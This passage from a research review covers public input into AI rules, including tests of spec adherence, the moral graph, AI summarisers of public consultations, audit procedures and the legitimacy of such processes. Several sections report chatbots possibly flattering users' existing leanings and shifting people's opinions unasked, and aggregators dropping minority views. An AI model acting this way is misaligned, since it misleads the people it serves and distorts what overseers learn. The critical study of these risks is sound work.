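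| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When five models give quite different answers and every answer breaks the written rules, the rules may not allow any acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts between OpenAI's instruction to assume that users have good intentions and its restrictions on dangerous information. If a request might come from a legitimate researcher, helping can violate the restrictions and refusing can violate the instruction.

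In other scenarios the text permitted too much. In one, a user in danger asked how to build a self-defence tool, and all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. The judges passed every response, whether or not it suggested other ways to stay safe.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, OpenAI's o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Two judges agreed 72% of the time on average, but judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would have agreed about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

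$$\kappa=\frac{0.72-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx0.42,$$

on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because everything in it was true, and another failed it because of what it left out. People would disagree about this too, so a better judge wouldn't remove the problem.

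The researchers wrote these scenarios to provoke problems, so the percentages are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary conversations. The models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well follow clear rules better, but where a text leaves a question undecided, they have no decision to follow.

When a text leaves a case open, a model could at least notice and ask a question, such as whether the friend has said when she might take the tablets. Bao and colleagues looked for this kind of behaviour in a 2026 pilot with 91 invented prompts and four models. They judged that only 13.7% of the 364 answers handled the conflict or missing information properly, or 27.2% including partial successes. They present the pilot as a demonstration, not a benchmark, and it didn't test whether models followed any particular text. But they rightly note that a test that scores single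 answers can treat a sensible question as unhelpful, and so can the training.

### Interpretation by precedent

Judges have long had to apply short, general rules to cases that nobody foresaw. They look at how earlier courts applied the rule, and their own decision becomes another example for the next judge. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that AI constitutions need something similar. The public would decide some cases as well as write principles, and the model would use those decisions to interpret the principles.

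Suppose a panel of citizens had decided three cases about secrets:

| Case | Panel's decision |
|---|---|
| A friend has confided that she is having an affair | Help the user keep the secret |
| A friend has saved up tablets and chosen a day | Help the user tell her sister |
| The same, but she is afraid of her sister | Help the user tell a doctor instead |

An assistant can no longer treat every secret as private, or assume that any relative is a suitable person to tell. But if the next user has a 16-year-old friend who is hardly eating, the assistant still has to decide whether her age matters more than the lack of an immediate threat. The essay acknowledges that several rules can fit the same precedents, and that judges then rely on values such as justice.

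A team at the University of Washington tried to find out which details matter. It took legal questions from an online forum and from case studies, and asked legal experts what would change their view of an AI's answer, such as learning that many of the people involved were minors. A language model then varied these details to produce new versions of each case, and members of the public judged the AI's answers to them. For the friend, this could show roughly where people stop protecting the secret. Nobody had used the method to train a model when the essay was written. Klingefjord and colleagues also object that it relies on experts the organisers choose beforehand.

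The essay also proposes that a constitution include higher-level principles for settling conflicts. For example, the majority's view should usually prevail, but not when basic rights are at stake. Here the public might add that protecting someone whose life is in danger takes priority over keeping a secret. "In danger" would also need interpreting, but this rule leaves less open to interpretation than two principles of equal rank.

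The most practical suggestion is to change the website that collected the American public's principles. After writing or choosing a principle, participants would see sample cases and decide how it should apply. Some cases would involve two principles, and people who had chosen different ones would judge the same case. If most of them wanted the assistant to write to the sister, the organisers could record that decision even if the participants disagreed about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". Asking participants about cases is a sensible use of their time, because many people find it easier to judge a case than to draft a rule for it.

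### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues try to collect this kind of detail from the start, in a process that OpenAI's programme for democratic inputs supported. They think people should contribute values, which they define as what a person pays attention to when making a choice, apart from purely practical considerations. Two people who say they value honesty may pay attention to quite different things.

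The process works like this:

1. A participant picks a difficult request to a chatbot. One of the three in the study came from a "Christian girl" who was considering an abortion and wanted to know what to do.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider, often asking about choices in the participant's own life. It then writes a *values card*, a title with a short list of things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes.
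3. Software merges cards that seem to express the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the software links the two cards for that context. The cards and links form the *moral graph*.

Value A is wiser than value B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. On parenting, for example, participants judged it wiser to ignite a child's curiosity than to instil discipline, because both are meant to lead to a sense of achievement and curiosity does so better.

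The researchers choose the winning cards with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which each card passes part of its score to the cards that people judged wiser. Suppose participants move from "keep the promise" to "stay close to the friend", and from there to "get help together with her". With standard settings, the three cards score about 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47. The last card wins even if few people compared it directly with the first. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023), an earlier proposal from the organisation behind the project, says there may be a trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy. It suggests a setting for how far the choice may move beyond the values people voted for directly, but somebody would have to choose that setting.

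### What 500 Americans made of it

The researchers tested the process on 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and the process produced 85 values and 100 links. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph, including people whose value hadn't won.

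On abortion, a card called "Informed Autonomy" rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. It was the most common card in 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph can bring out relevant experience without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. The result is encouraging but concerns only one card in one graph.

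The study also included two Polis consultations with 300 people each, and the moral graph did better than Polis on every question about legitimacy. The comparison is somewhat skewed towards the moral graph, since its participants had a personal conversation and received a card about themselves.

Some of the agreement may come from what the interview leaves out. One participant began by writing that the girl shouldn't have an abortion because it would be murder. After several questions, GPT-4 gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that the chatbot shouldn't encourage Muslims or Buddhists to follow what she considered false religions. GPT-4 explained that the card concerned its conversations with her, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians". GPT-4 then ended the interview. The winning card in that part of the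 graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", concerns a person's own relationship with their faith. She meant that abortion is wrong and that other religions are false, and a model that followed the winning card would act on neither belief. Klingefjord and colleagues would say that the interview found a value that others could share behind an ideological slogan.

The stories may also have influenced the answers, because GPT-4 was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. They also found that participants chose cards from other people's topics about as often as cards from their own (38.3% of the time against 38.2%), which they see as evidence that the values apply to new situations. Overly general cards could produce the same result, although the software had already selected cards close to each participant's concerns.

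In the friend's case, the graph would improve on "protect privacy" and "prevent harm" because it links values to contexts. But a model would still have to recognise the context. If it classifies the conversation as "when someone shares a secret", it may use a different card from the one for "when someone may be in danger", so both readings would still be possible.

The paper leaves training to future work, and its sample conversation comes from GPT-4 with instructions to look up suitable cards. So even on difficult subjects, the study measures what people thought of the graph, not of a model's behaviour. The same organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, later trained *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a small model, to mark parts of its answers with the values behind them. Its training conversations were synthetic, with moral reasoning supplied by a chain of prompts, and its documentation mentions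 neither the participants' graph nor any results. Klingefjord promised an evaluation by crowd workers in *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for the follow-up work, but the final report on that grant contains no findings.

### Asking the participants again

A developer could measure fidelity to the text much more directly by training a model on it and showing the original participants how the model handles new cases. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise that a full assessment would need people's opinions of a trained model's behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 exercise did part of such a test by having participants and a model applying the Model Spec rank the same answers. But those participants hadn't written the Spec, so the exercise couldn't show whether OpenAI had carried out their intentions.

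The organisers would write cases that played no part in drafting the text or training the model. Participants would read each case with the model's answer and decide whether the answer was what they had meant. Separately, several judges who had only the text would decide whether it allowed the answer. With 200 cases, the results might look like this:

| | Text allows the answer | Text forbids the answer |
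|---|---|---|
| Participants accept it | 130: the process worked | 15: the wording is too strict, as with CPR |
| Participants reject it | 35: the text is too vague or lacks a rule | 20: the training failed |

The model would score 82.5% if its answers were checked only against the text, which is close to Anthropic's score in SpecEval. Participants would have accepted only 72.5% of the answers. Existing adherence tests can't detect the 35 answers that comply with the text but not with what the people who wrote it wanted.

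People may approve of any reasonable answer, so the test would need to mix in unlabelled answers from a comparable model trained on a different text. Participants will also disagree. If 55% want the assistant to write to the friend's sister and 45% don't, no single answer could satisfy everyone, so the organisers should report the split. Some people will have changed their minds, so organisers should show participants their original statements and ask what they meant then and what they want now. Like OpenAI's exercise, the test would miss effects that appear only across many conversations.

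None of this would be very expensive. If 1,000 participants each judged 20 answers and spent two minutes on each, they would work about 670 hours in total. Paying them $15 an hour, the top rate in Konya and colleagues' project, would cost about $10,000, plus the cost of recruiting them and running the test. The developer could add the participants' decisions to the text as precedents, retrain the model, and test it again on cases nobody had seen.

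## Whether an AI aggregator represents what people said

A model could follow a public text perfectly and still do things the public never wanted, if the text misreported people's views. Language models now do much of this reporting, by summarising comments, drafting group statements or speaking for people who aren't present. These aggregators can drop minority views, fill gaps in what people said with the model's own assumptions, change people's minds while helping them, or reward those who learn to manipulate them. These failures need different remedies. A longer summary might leave out fewer opinions, but it wouldn't stop a campaign group from submitting the same comment 40 times.

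### Unusual opinions in a summary

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of 18 language models on the simplest of these jobs. For each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, 300 Americans each wrote an opinion, and the models summarised samples of between 10 and 300 opinions. There were too many summaries and opinions for people to compare them all, so the researchers asked 4,500 other people to judge some of the summaries and trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how people would judge a summary.

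They identified minorities in two ways. On two of the questions, they collected 1,000 new opinions and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented people who said it did less well than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about how AI had changed people's lives. They also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower on average than the others, and the gap was similar for every model. For opinions chosen at random, the gap was only 0.001.

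The minority gap is over 30 times the random one. This is good evidence that chance didn't produce it, but the ratio is a poor guide to its size because a random gap should be close to zero. The minority gap of 0.036 comes to about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale that people used. An average this small can still hide a few opinions that are left out completely. Some probably should be left out, such as one participant's comment about using AI to ferment kombucha.

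The two minorities hardly overlapped. People who felt outnumbered often held fairly common opinions, and people with rare opinions often didn't realise they were rare, so organisers can't find this second group just by asking who feels different. DeliberationJudge's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the next best model). It may be worse at detecting unusual opinions, because fewer of them appeared in its training data, and this would exaggerate the gap.

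Governments already use such tools on real consultations. The UK government's Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work, according to Think Digital Partners' *government built ai consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for the tool, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers. An F1 score measures how closely two reviewers agree on which themes appear in each response, with 1 meaning complete agreement.

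Consult agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But it sorts responses into themes that officials have already approved, so missing an objection that isn't among those themes can't count as an error. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports that in an earlier trial in Scotland, with about 2,000 responses, using Consult had a negligible effect on the overall ranking of themes. A concern that only three people raised would hardly affect that ranking, whether or not Consult found it.

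Canada's government used four language models to identify common themes in 64,600 responses to a consultation on AI. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, criticised how the government presented the results. Using several models is a sensible precaution against the quirks of any one model, but the British and American results suggest that identifying common themes was not the main difficulty.

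### What the model adds by itself

An AI representative often has to answer a question its person never discussed, and it can then only guess from its notes and training. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how wide a range of opinions models offer when they have nobody's comments to work from. Its benchmark, OvertonBench, is named after the Overton window, the range of positions that people regard as reasonable.

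About 1,200 Americans each answered three of 60 questions, voted on one another's answers, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their own perspective. The researchers grouped people who voted alike. They counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members gave the model's answer an average of at least 4 out of 5. If $W(x)$ is the set of viewpoints on question $x$, then

$$\text{coverage}(x)=\frac{\text{number of viewpoints in }W(x)\text{ that the answer covers}}{|W(x)|}.$$

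On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only stricter laws, which about 61% of participants favoured, and a mixed position held by about 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of supporters would raise the score to about 0.66, so a model can represent most people while leaving out most viewpoints.

The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight answers represented it would raise the score only to 0.69. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody had asked them to list every reasonable position, so the scores show what a model is likely to produce when it lacks people's own words, not that it summarises badly.

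*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with claims from real online discussions and found that the answers covered fewer of those claims when the model knew what the user believed. If an organiser tells the model what the council hopes to hear, its summary might also cover fewer of the participants' claims.

Simulated groups have the opposite problem, at least at the start. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' guesses about Democrats' and Republicans' survey answers with the groups' real answers and with other people's guesses. The models mostly placed Republicans too far to the right and Democrats too far to the left, so a simulated debate between them could begin with more conflict than a real one. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes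 a persistent mismatch between models' outputs and the spread of human opinion, but cites work suggesting that careful prompts, calibration and further training can bring the two close together. Even so, a model that reproduces a group's percentages can still misjudge individual members, whose views an AI representative has to get right.

Debate may make simulated people too similar. Anthis and colleagues cite two studies of interacting agents. Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024) assigned agents different political positions and found that they drifted towards the model's own views as they argued. Ashery and colleagues (2025) found that agents developed collective biases that none of them had individually. Both studies used older models.

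The newer evidence is mixed. Anthis and colleagues' own agents, which ran on 2026 models, quickly agreed on rules for AI swarms, as one would expect if they were drifting towards the same position. But they still pulled budgets towards what their own people wanted, so they had not fully converged. Neither experiment measured drift directly. A direct test would record the model's position when it has no role to play, then check whether each agent moves towards that position during the debate. The agents in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) fill in the same survey before and after a simulated discussion, which would suit such a test. But the second prompt tells them to update their answers, which might cause some of the movement.

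### Conversations that change people's minds

A tool can change a person's opinion before recording it accurately. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll as the standard for judging such influence. Its argument is that people will never agree on which way a chatbot should move political opinion, but they might agree that a fair discussion is a legitimate way to change someone's mind. If a chatbot moves opinions as such discussions do, that is some reason to think its influence is acceptable.

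They took 65 policy proposals from four polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had run in the United States:

| Deliberative poll | US participants | Subjects taken from it |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy, 2021 | 962 | Emissions targets and energy sources |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform, 2022 | 582 | Ranked-choice voting and voting rules |
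| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, 2023 | 393 | How chatbots should behave |

In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans rated a set of these proposals from 0 to 10, talked to a chatbot, and rated them again. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and the control group discussed travel. Each person talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes, and participants sent an average of 6.6 messages.

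About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points, in either direction, on the political proposals and 1.30 on the ones about chatbots. The average shift on a proposal tended to be larger where the polls had recorded a larger shift in the same direction. This association was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), but not in the control group (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so merely talking to a chatbot doesn't explain it.

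The spread of opinion narrowed in the polls, where the standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13, but widened after the chatbot conversations, where it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the others. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and didn't shrink after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a political opponent to tell users what they want to hear, but didn't test this. The increase in spread wasn't significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so some of it may come from answering the same questions twice.

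The six models had very similar effects, even though participants found DeepSeek's model compelling and enjoyable and rated GPT-5 considerably lower. A user's impression of a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them. The similar effects also suggest that an assembly wouldn't balance the models' influence merely by giving each table a different one.

### Why matching a poll proves little

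Suppose 100 people all rate a proposal at 5. In one process, everyone learns something and moves to 5.5. In another, a chatbot flatters people's existing leanings, so 50 move to 8 and 50 to 3. The average is 5.5 in both, but only the first looks like successful deliberation. Hewitt and colleagues' results on the spread of opinion are a much milder version of this.

A biased chatbot can also match the direction of the shifts in the polls. If people in the polls moved left on eight of ten proposals, a chatbot that always pushed people to the left would match the polls on those eight. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shifts, so a chatbot that moved everyone three times as far as the polls did could match them equally well. And because the polls took place before these models came out, the models' training data may include reports of the results.

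A poll isn't a perfect standard either. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing, and what people concluded about chatbots in 2023 may already be out of date. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a model might sometimes score badly because it informed people better than the poll did. They treat similarity to the poll's results as only a prima facie case in favor of a model's influence, and warn developers against training models to achieve it. Given these limits, the benchmark seems best used as a warning when a model pushes opinion against the result of deliberation, especially where its developer would profit.

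An aggregator also faces a stricter requirement than a discussion partner, because it should not change the opinions it collects. People join a deliberation expecting to hear arguments, but they expect an AI interviewer to record the opinion they already hold. Even a beneficial influence would make that record less accurate. Organisers can check for influence by asking people for their view on a plain form before and after the interview, and comparing them with a control group that fills in the form twice without being interviewed.

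### People who learn how the system works

Anthis and colleagues provide the best numbers on gaming. In their simulation, simulated people's agents gained influence by writing more, conceding less or running on a different model. This shows that such weaknesses exist, but not how often real participants would exploit them.

Summaries can also misstate how many people hold a view. Suppose that 15 of 100 people raise an objection independently, and a campaign group then submits 40 copies of it. The objection appears in 55 of 140 comments, or 39% instead of 15%. Merging duplicates, as Anthropic's team did, would remove the copies but could also reduce the 15 independent objections to one. Organisers can avoid both errors by counting people instead of texts. This is easy when members are chosen by lottery, because the organisers know who they are, but with an open web form they can't be sure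 who sent each comment.

### An audit anyone could run

An outsider could check a summary for all of these failures except the change in people's minds, which requires the earlier test. The outsider needs the comments, a record of which person wrote each, and permission to contact them:

1. Before looking at the summary, two people read the comments separately and list the distinct views and who holds each one. They then settle their differences.
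2. For coverage, they mark which of these views the summary includes. They also mark any statement in the summary that they can't trace to a comment.
3. For proportionality, they compare the share of people who hold each view with the share of the summary it receives.
4. For recognition, they ask every participant how well the summary represents their own view, and report the result separately for each view.
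5. For stability, they have the model write the summary again many times, with the comments in a different order each time, and then repeat this with another company's model.

People should make the list in the first step because models have trouble with it. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints and misread concessions, as when someone grants that a plan is expensive before supporting it. Models also aren't fully reliable judges of representation. On part of OvertonBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked seventh of eight models, but it would have ranked second if a model's predictions had replaced people's ratings of it.

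Coverage needs the tracing requirement because a summary could otherwise pass by including every imaginable view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models' answers, which can seem more pluralistic if they add views that nobody supports. Tracing also helps readers. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that summarises comments from council meetings and cites the original comment for each point. Among 72 participants, the share who felt that local government heard their voice rose from 28% to 46% after they used the tool. Their belief that speakers influence the council barely changed, which is reasonable because a good summary doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

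For a slate of several statements, organisers should also say which rule of proportionality they used. According to *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), two very popular opinions in a slate of seven can be enough to satisfy a common rule, justified representation, which leaves organisers free to choose the other five. The balanced version described earlier is stricter but may still select opinions that nearly repeat each other.

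Auditors could read 100 short comments in an afternoon or less. With 50,000, they would have to take a random sample. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one person with a view that 1% of people hold, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% hold it. For views that rare, auditors could add invented comments expressing them to a copy of the data and check whether the summary includes those views.

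### Fifteen people and twenty summaries

Suppose 100 members of a panel comment on whether a chatbot should remember earlier conversations by default. Fifteen object that a violent partner who shares the user's device could find out what the user has confided. Auditors have the AI aggregator summarize the comments 20 times, and seven of the summaries include the objection.

Including the objection in 7 of 20 summaries does not represent it proportionally, even though 35% is more than double the objectors' 15% share of the panel. Proportionality concerns how much space a view gets in a summary. In a 400-word summary, 15% of the space is 60 words. If the objection gets 60 words when it appears and none otherwise, it averages 21 words, or about 5%. The public will also normally read only one summary, which has a 65% chance of leaving the objection out. An organiser who disliked the objection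 could rerun the model until it disappeared, which would usually take one or two attempts.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often the objection appears. The 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 57%, so at best the model omits the objection more than four times in ten. To see whether order matters, the auditors could put the 15 objectors first in ten of the runs and last in the other ten. If the objection appeared five times in the first ten and twice in the others, that would be only weak evidence that order matters, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time. In an appendix, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports no consistent effect of a comment's position for two models, although its introduction lists order bias among the findings and Enríquez and colleagues cite the paper for that finding. Order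 may well matter less than the model's ordinary randomness, but the check takes almost no extra work.

If another company's model included the objection in 18 of 20 runs, whether the council heard about violent partners would depend on the choice of supplier. Agreement between the two models would be less informative, because both might omit the same things.

The auditors would then ask the 15 people who raised the objection to rate the summary. A summary that mentions "some privacy concerns" might count as covering the objection, but these people could still give it 2 out of 5 because it leaves out the danger. If the other 85 participants gave it a 4, the average across all 100 would be 3.7, which would barely reflect the low ratings.

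Organisers can fix much of the problem cheaply by collecting every view that appears in any of several runs and having a person write the final version. If the true rate at which runs include the objection is 35%, the chance that five runs all miss it is $0.65^5$, or about 12%, and for 20 runs it is about 1 in 5,500. Repeating runs doesn't help with a view that the model always leaves out, so organisers should decide beforehand what must appear however few people say it. A credible report of serious harm seems a good candidate.

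### Human facilitators and note-takers

Human facilitators can also steer a group, as Bilhac noted, and a tired note-taker may miss what the last speaker says. Governments can fail to use public input even when no software is involved. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined consultations on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia. These received 510, 326 and 73 comments respectively, and officials could have read the smallest set in a morning. The paper found that policy reflected little or none of what the public said.

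AI has been compared directly with people on only parts of the job. Judging by the British figures, Consult seems to sort responses into themes about as consistently as people do. Judges thought the Habermas Machine included the minority's view about as well as amateur mediators did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* didn't compare its models with human summarisers, so it can't show whether the gap for unusual opinions would be smaller or larger with people. DeliberationBench compares a ten-minute AI chat with a moderated poll, so it doesn't show whether a chat with a human stranger would have spread opinions out just as much.

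The audit could supply the missing comparison between the model's summaries and human ones. Organisers would give 20 experienced note-takers the same 100 comments and word limit, then count how many mention the violent partner. If only five do, the model's seven seems reasonable, and the organisers should mainly improve the procedure around it. If 18 do, they should pay a note-taker to write the summaries instead.

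## What would make the result legitimate, and what public input does not yet decide

A developer could record participants' views carefully, train a model that follows the public's text closely, and still have no good answer for a user who asks why that text should apply to her. People accept rules more readily when they believe the process behind them was fair. This belief is called perceived legitimacy, and a survey can measure it. Normative legitimacy depends on facts about the process, such as who had a vote and whether the company was free to ignore the result. Participants can be wrong about those facts or never learn them.

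Philosophers disagree about which facts matter most. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) lists three common justifications of democracy: that open deliberation and self-government make the use of power legitimate, that sharing power respects people's equality and keeps some from dominating others, and that many people can decide better than a few. High fairness ratings, like those people gave their AI representatives, are weak evidence that a process achieves any of these. Rose hopes that consulting the public will ease anxiety about AI and increase its adoption, but a convincing imitation of consultation might do both.

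### An experiment in which everybody lost

Political scientists call it losers' consent when people on the losing side still accept a decision. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could strengthen it. They recruited 181 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic job applicants. After each vote, they saw a decision that went against them.

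The researchers varied whether participants had been interviewed by an AI and whether they saw a map of the crowd before the decision. The interview took place earlier and lasted 45 minutes, covering participants' lives and opinions. A language model had placed each interviewed person on the map by predicted support for the proposal. Clicking on a person opened a short life story, with excerpts in that person's own voice. Participants who saw the map had to open three profiles, from people with low, medium and high predicted support. Both the interview and the map were given to 42 people, while 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the map, and 47 had neither.

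For each survey measure $Y$, the researchers estimated

$$Y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{AI}_i+\beta_2\,\text{Map}_i+\beta_3(\text{AI}_i\times\text{Map}_i)+\gamma^{\top}X_i,$$

where AI and Map are 1 for people who had the interview or saw the map and 0 for everyone else, and $X$ holds traits such as age and political views. In this equation, $\beta_2$ is the effect of the map on people who hadn't taken the interview. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

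| Measure | Effect of the map | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | +0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the outcome | +0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to abide by it | +0.34 | 0.06 |
| Sense that one's input mattered | +0.29 | 0.06 |

These are large gains for an average of about six minutes of listening. The interview made people feel more heard (+0.51), but it reduced the map's effect on trust by 0.53, so interviewed participants gained only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and resented losing more. If so, the problem could be worse in longer processes, whose participants invest far more than 45 minutes. Neither the gain in trust nor the gain in understanding came with a measurable change in support for the policies.

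The researchers had arranged for participants to lose. They chose which profiles each participant saw so that the map would match the decision. Someone who favoured a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and an opponent saw the reverse. One participant suspected that the percentages "were not real", but accepted the profiles as genuine after hearing their own recording. The profiles were genuine, but the decisions had nothing to do with how people voted, and the map still greatly increased people's trust in them. This was a sensible way to study losing, and it also shows how far the two kinds of legitimacy can differ.

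Fulay and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they set out to measure perceptions. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the voices from that of the other features, and that they studied only people who lost. The decisions also had no consequences, so participants who said they would abide by a $30 minimum wage didn't have to live with one. In follow-up interviews, some participants raised points that bear on normative legitimacy. One objected that majority support alone is "not a reason" for a policy. Others wanted to revise proposals or vote again, and one said they would honour the result but asked whether they could protest and write letters.

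### How much power the public gets

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for the transfer of power, called Democracy Levels, which they modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI may go in persuading people:

| Level | What the public process does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them |
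| L1 | Informs | The company asks for recommendations and interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies | The public's rules apply unless the company amends or vetoes them through a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds | The company can't veto them, unless a procedure fixed beforehand finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition is met, such as the launch of a new model |
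| L5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

A higher level isn't always better. If a process leaves its participants uninformed or is easy to manipulate, binding a company to the result commits it to a poor decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask how representative, informed, deliberative and robust a process is, whether the company can legally and technically bind itself, and whether outside watchdogs monitor it.

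They place Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI at L1, with some hesitation. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project set the question of how a chatbot should behave, and the moderators removed statements outside it. Anthropic could reject any part of the public's answer without giving a reason. It trained a research model on the whole resulting constitution but, according to Ovadya and colleagues, used only one clause to train a model that it released. The team that trained the research model also tested it, and didn't measure how often it followed its constitution.

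Anthropic could have moved up the scale without any new technology. It could have reached L2 by publishing its rules for merging, rewording and rejecting statements before anyone voted, and L3 by making a binding commitment to adopt the result. OpenAI's later exercise, in which its own reviewers chose which changes to adopt, also seems to be at L1.

One weakness of the scale is that it measures how much power people have over a question but not how much the question matters. A developer could reach L3 by letting a perfectly representative assembly decide something minor, such as how its chatbot greets users. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts, operates at L4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings bind Meta, but at L1 when it advises on the policies behind them. Frazier also notes that the board is made up of lawyers, former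 policymakers and civil society figures with no direct connection to users.

### Which questions reach the public

Most of the developers' exercises asked about a chatbot's tone, defaults and treatment of contested subjects. A company makes many decisions before any of these come up. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) go through those decisions in order, from whether anyone should build the system at all, through which data to collect and what to optimise for, to whether the finished system is good enough to deploy.

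They treat each of these as a problem in social choice theory. Take a program that filters job applications. People might approve of it only if it is not too biased, which they could measure by the gap between groups in the share of qualified applicants it rejects. Suppose five representatives would tolerate gaps of at most 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 percentage points. The average is 3.8 and the median is 3. If the most lenient representative, perhaps speaking for employers, exaggerates and asks for 50, the average rises to 12.2, but the median stays at 3. Bachmann and colleagues therefore recommend medians for setting thresholds. For choosing the measures, they suggest voting rules that select several options and give different groups fair representation. They know of no method that does both at once with guarantees of fairness.

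Ovadya and colleagues leave open which decisions should go to the public, but they think the moral case for doing so is strongest when a decision affects third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of consulting them. Releasing a model that can break into computer systems meets all three conditions, since the people harmed could include patients in a hospital that is attacked. The case is weaker for decisions about a chatbot's jokes, because a user who dislikes them can generally switch to another chatbot. Developers have mostly consulted the public on decisions of this second kind, where its claim to decide is weakest. The June 2023 assembly on AI risks was a partial exception, though it produced only a ranking.

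There are decent reasons for caution about public control over releases, since some of the evidence is secret and few people could judge it quickly. But instead of voting on every model, a public body could set thresholds in advance, as in the hiring example, and leave the testing to specialists. Bachmann and colleagues point out that it may still be unclear whether a system has met a threshold, so somebody must also have the authority to decide that. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 forum post, argues that people lump several functions together as AI governance, and that citizens' assemblies suit some better than others.

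Whoever draws up the agenda also decides how much each group's preferences count at each stage. Bachmann and colleagues want that weighting decided democratically too, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers, because a company could otherwise use technical arguments to override the public. But someone would still have to convene the council and choose the experts, so this would only reduce the problem.

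### Promises to follow the public's decision

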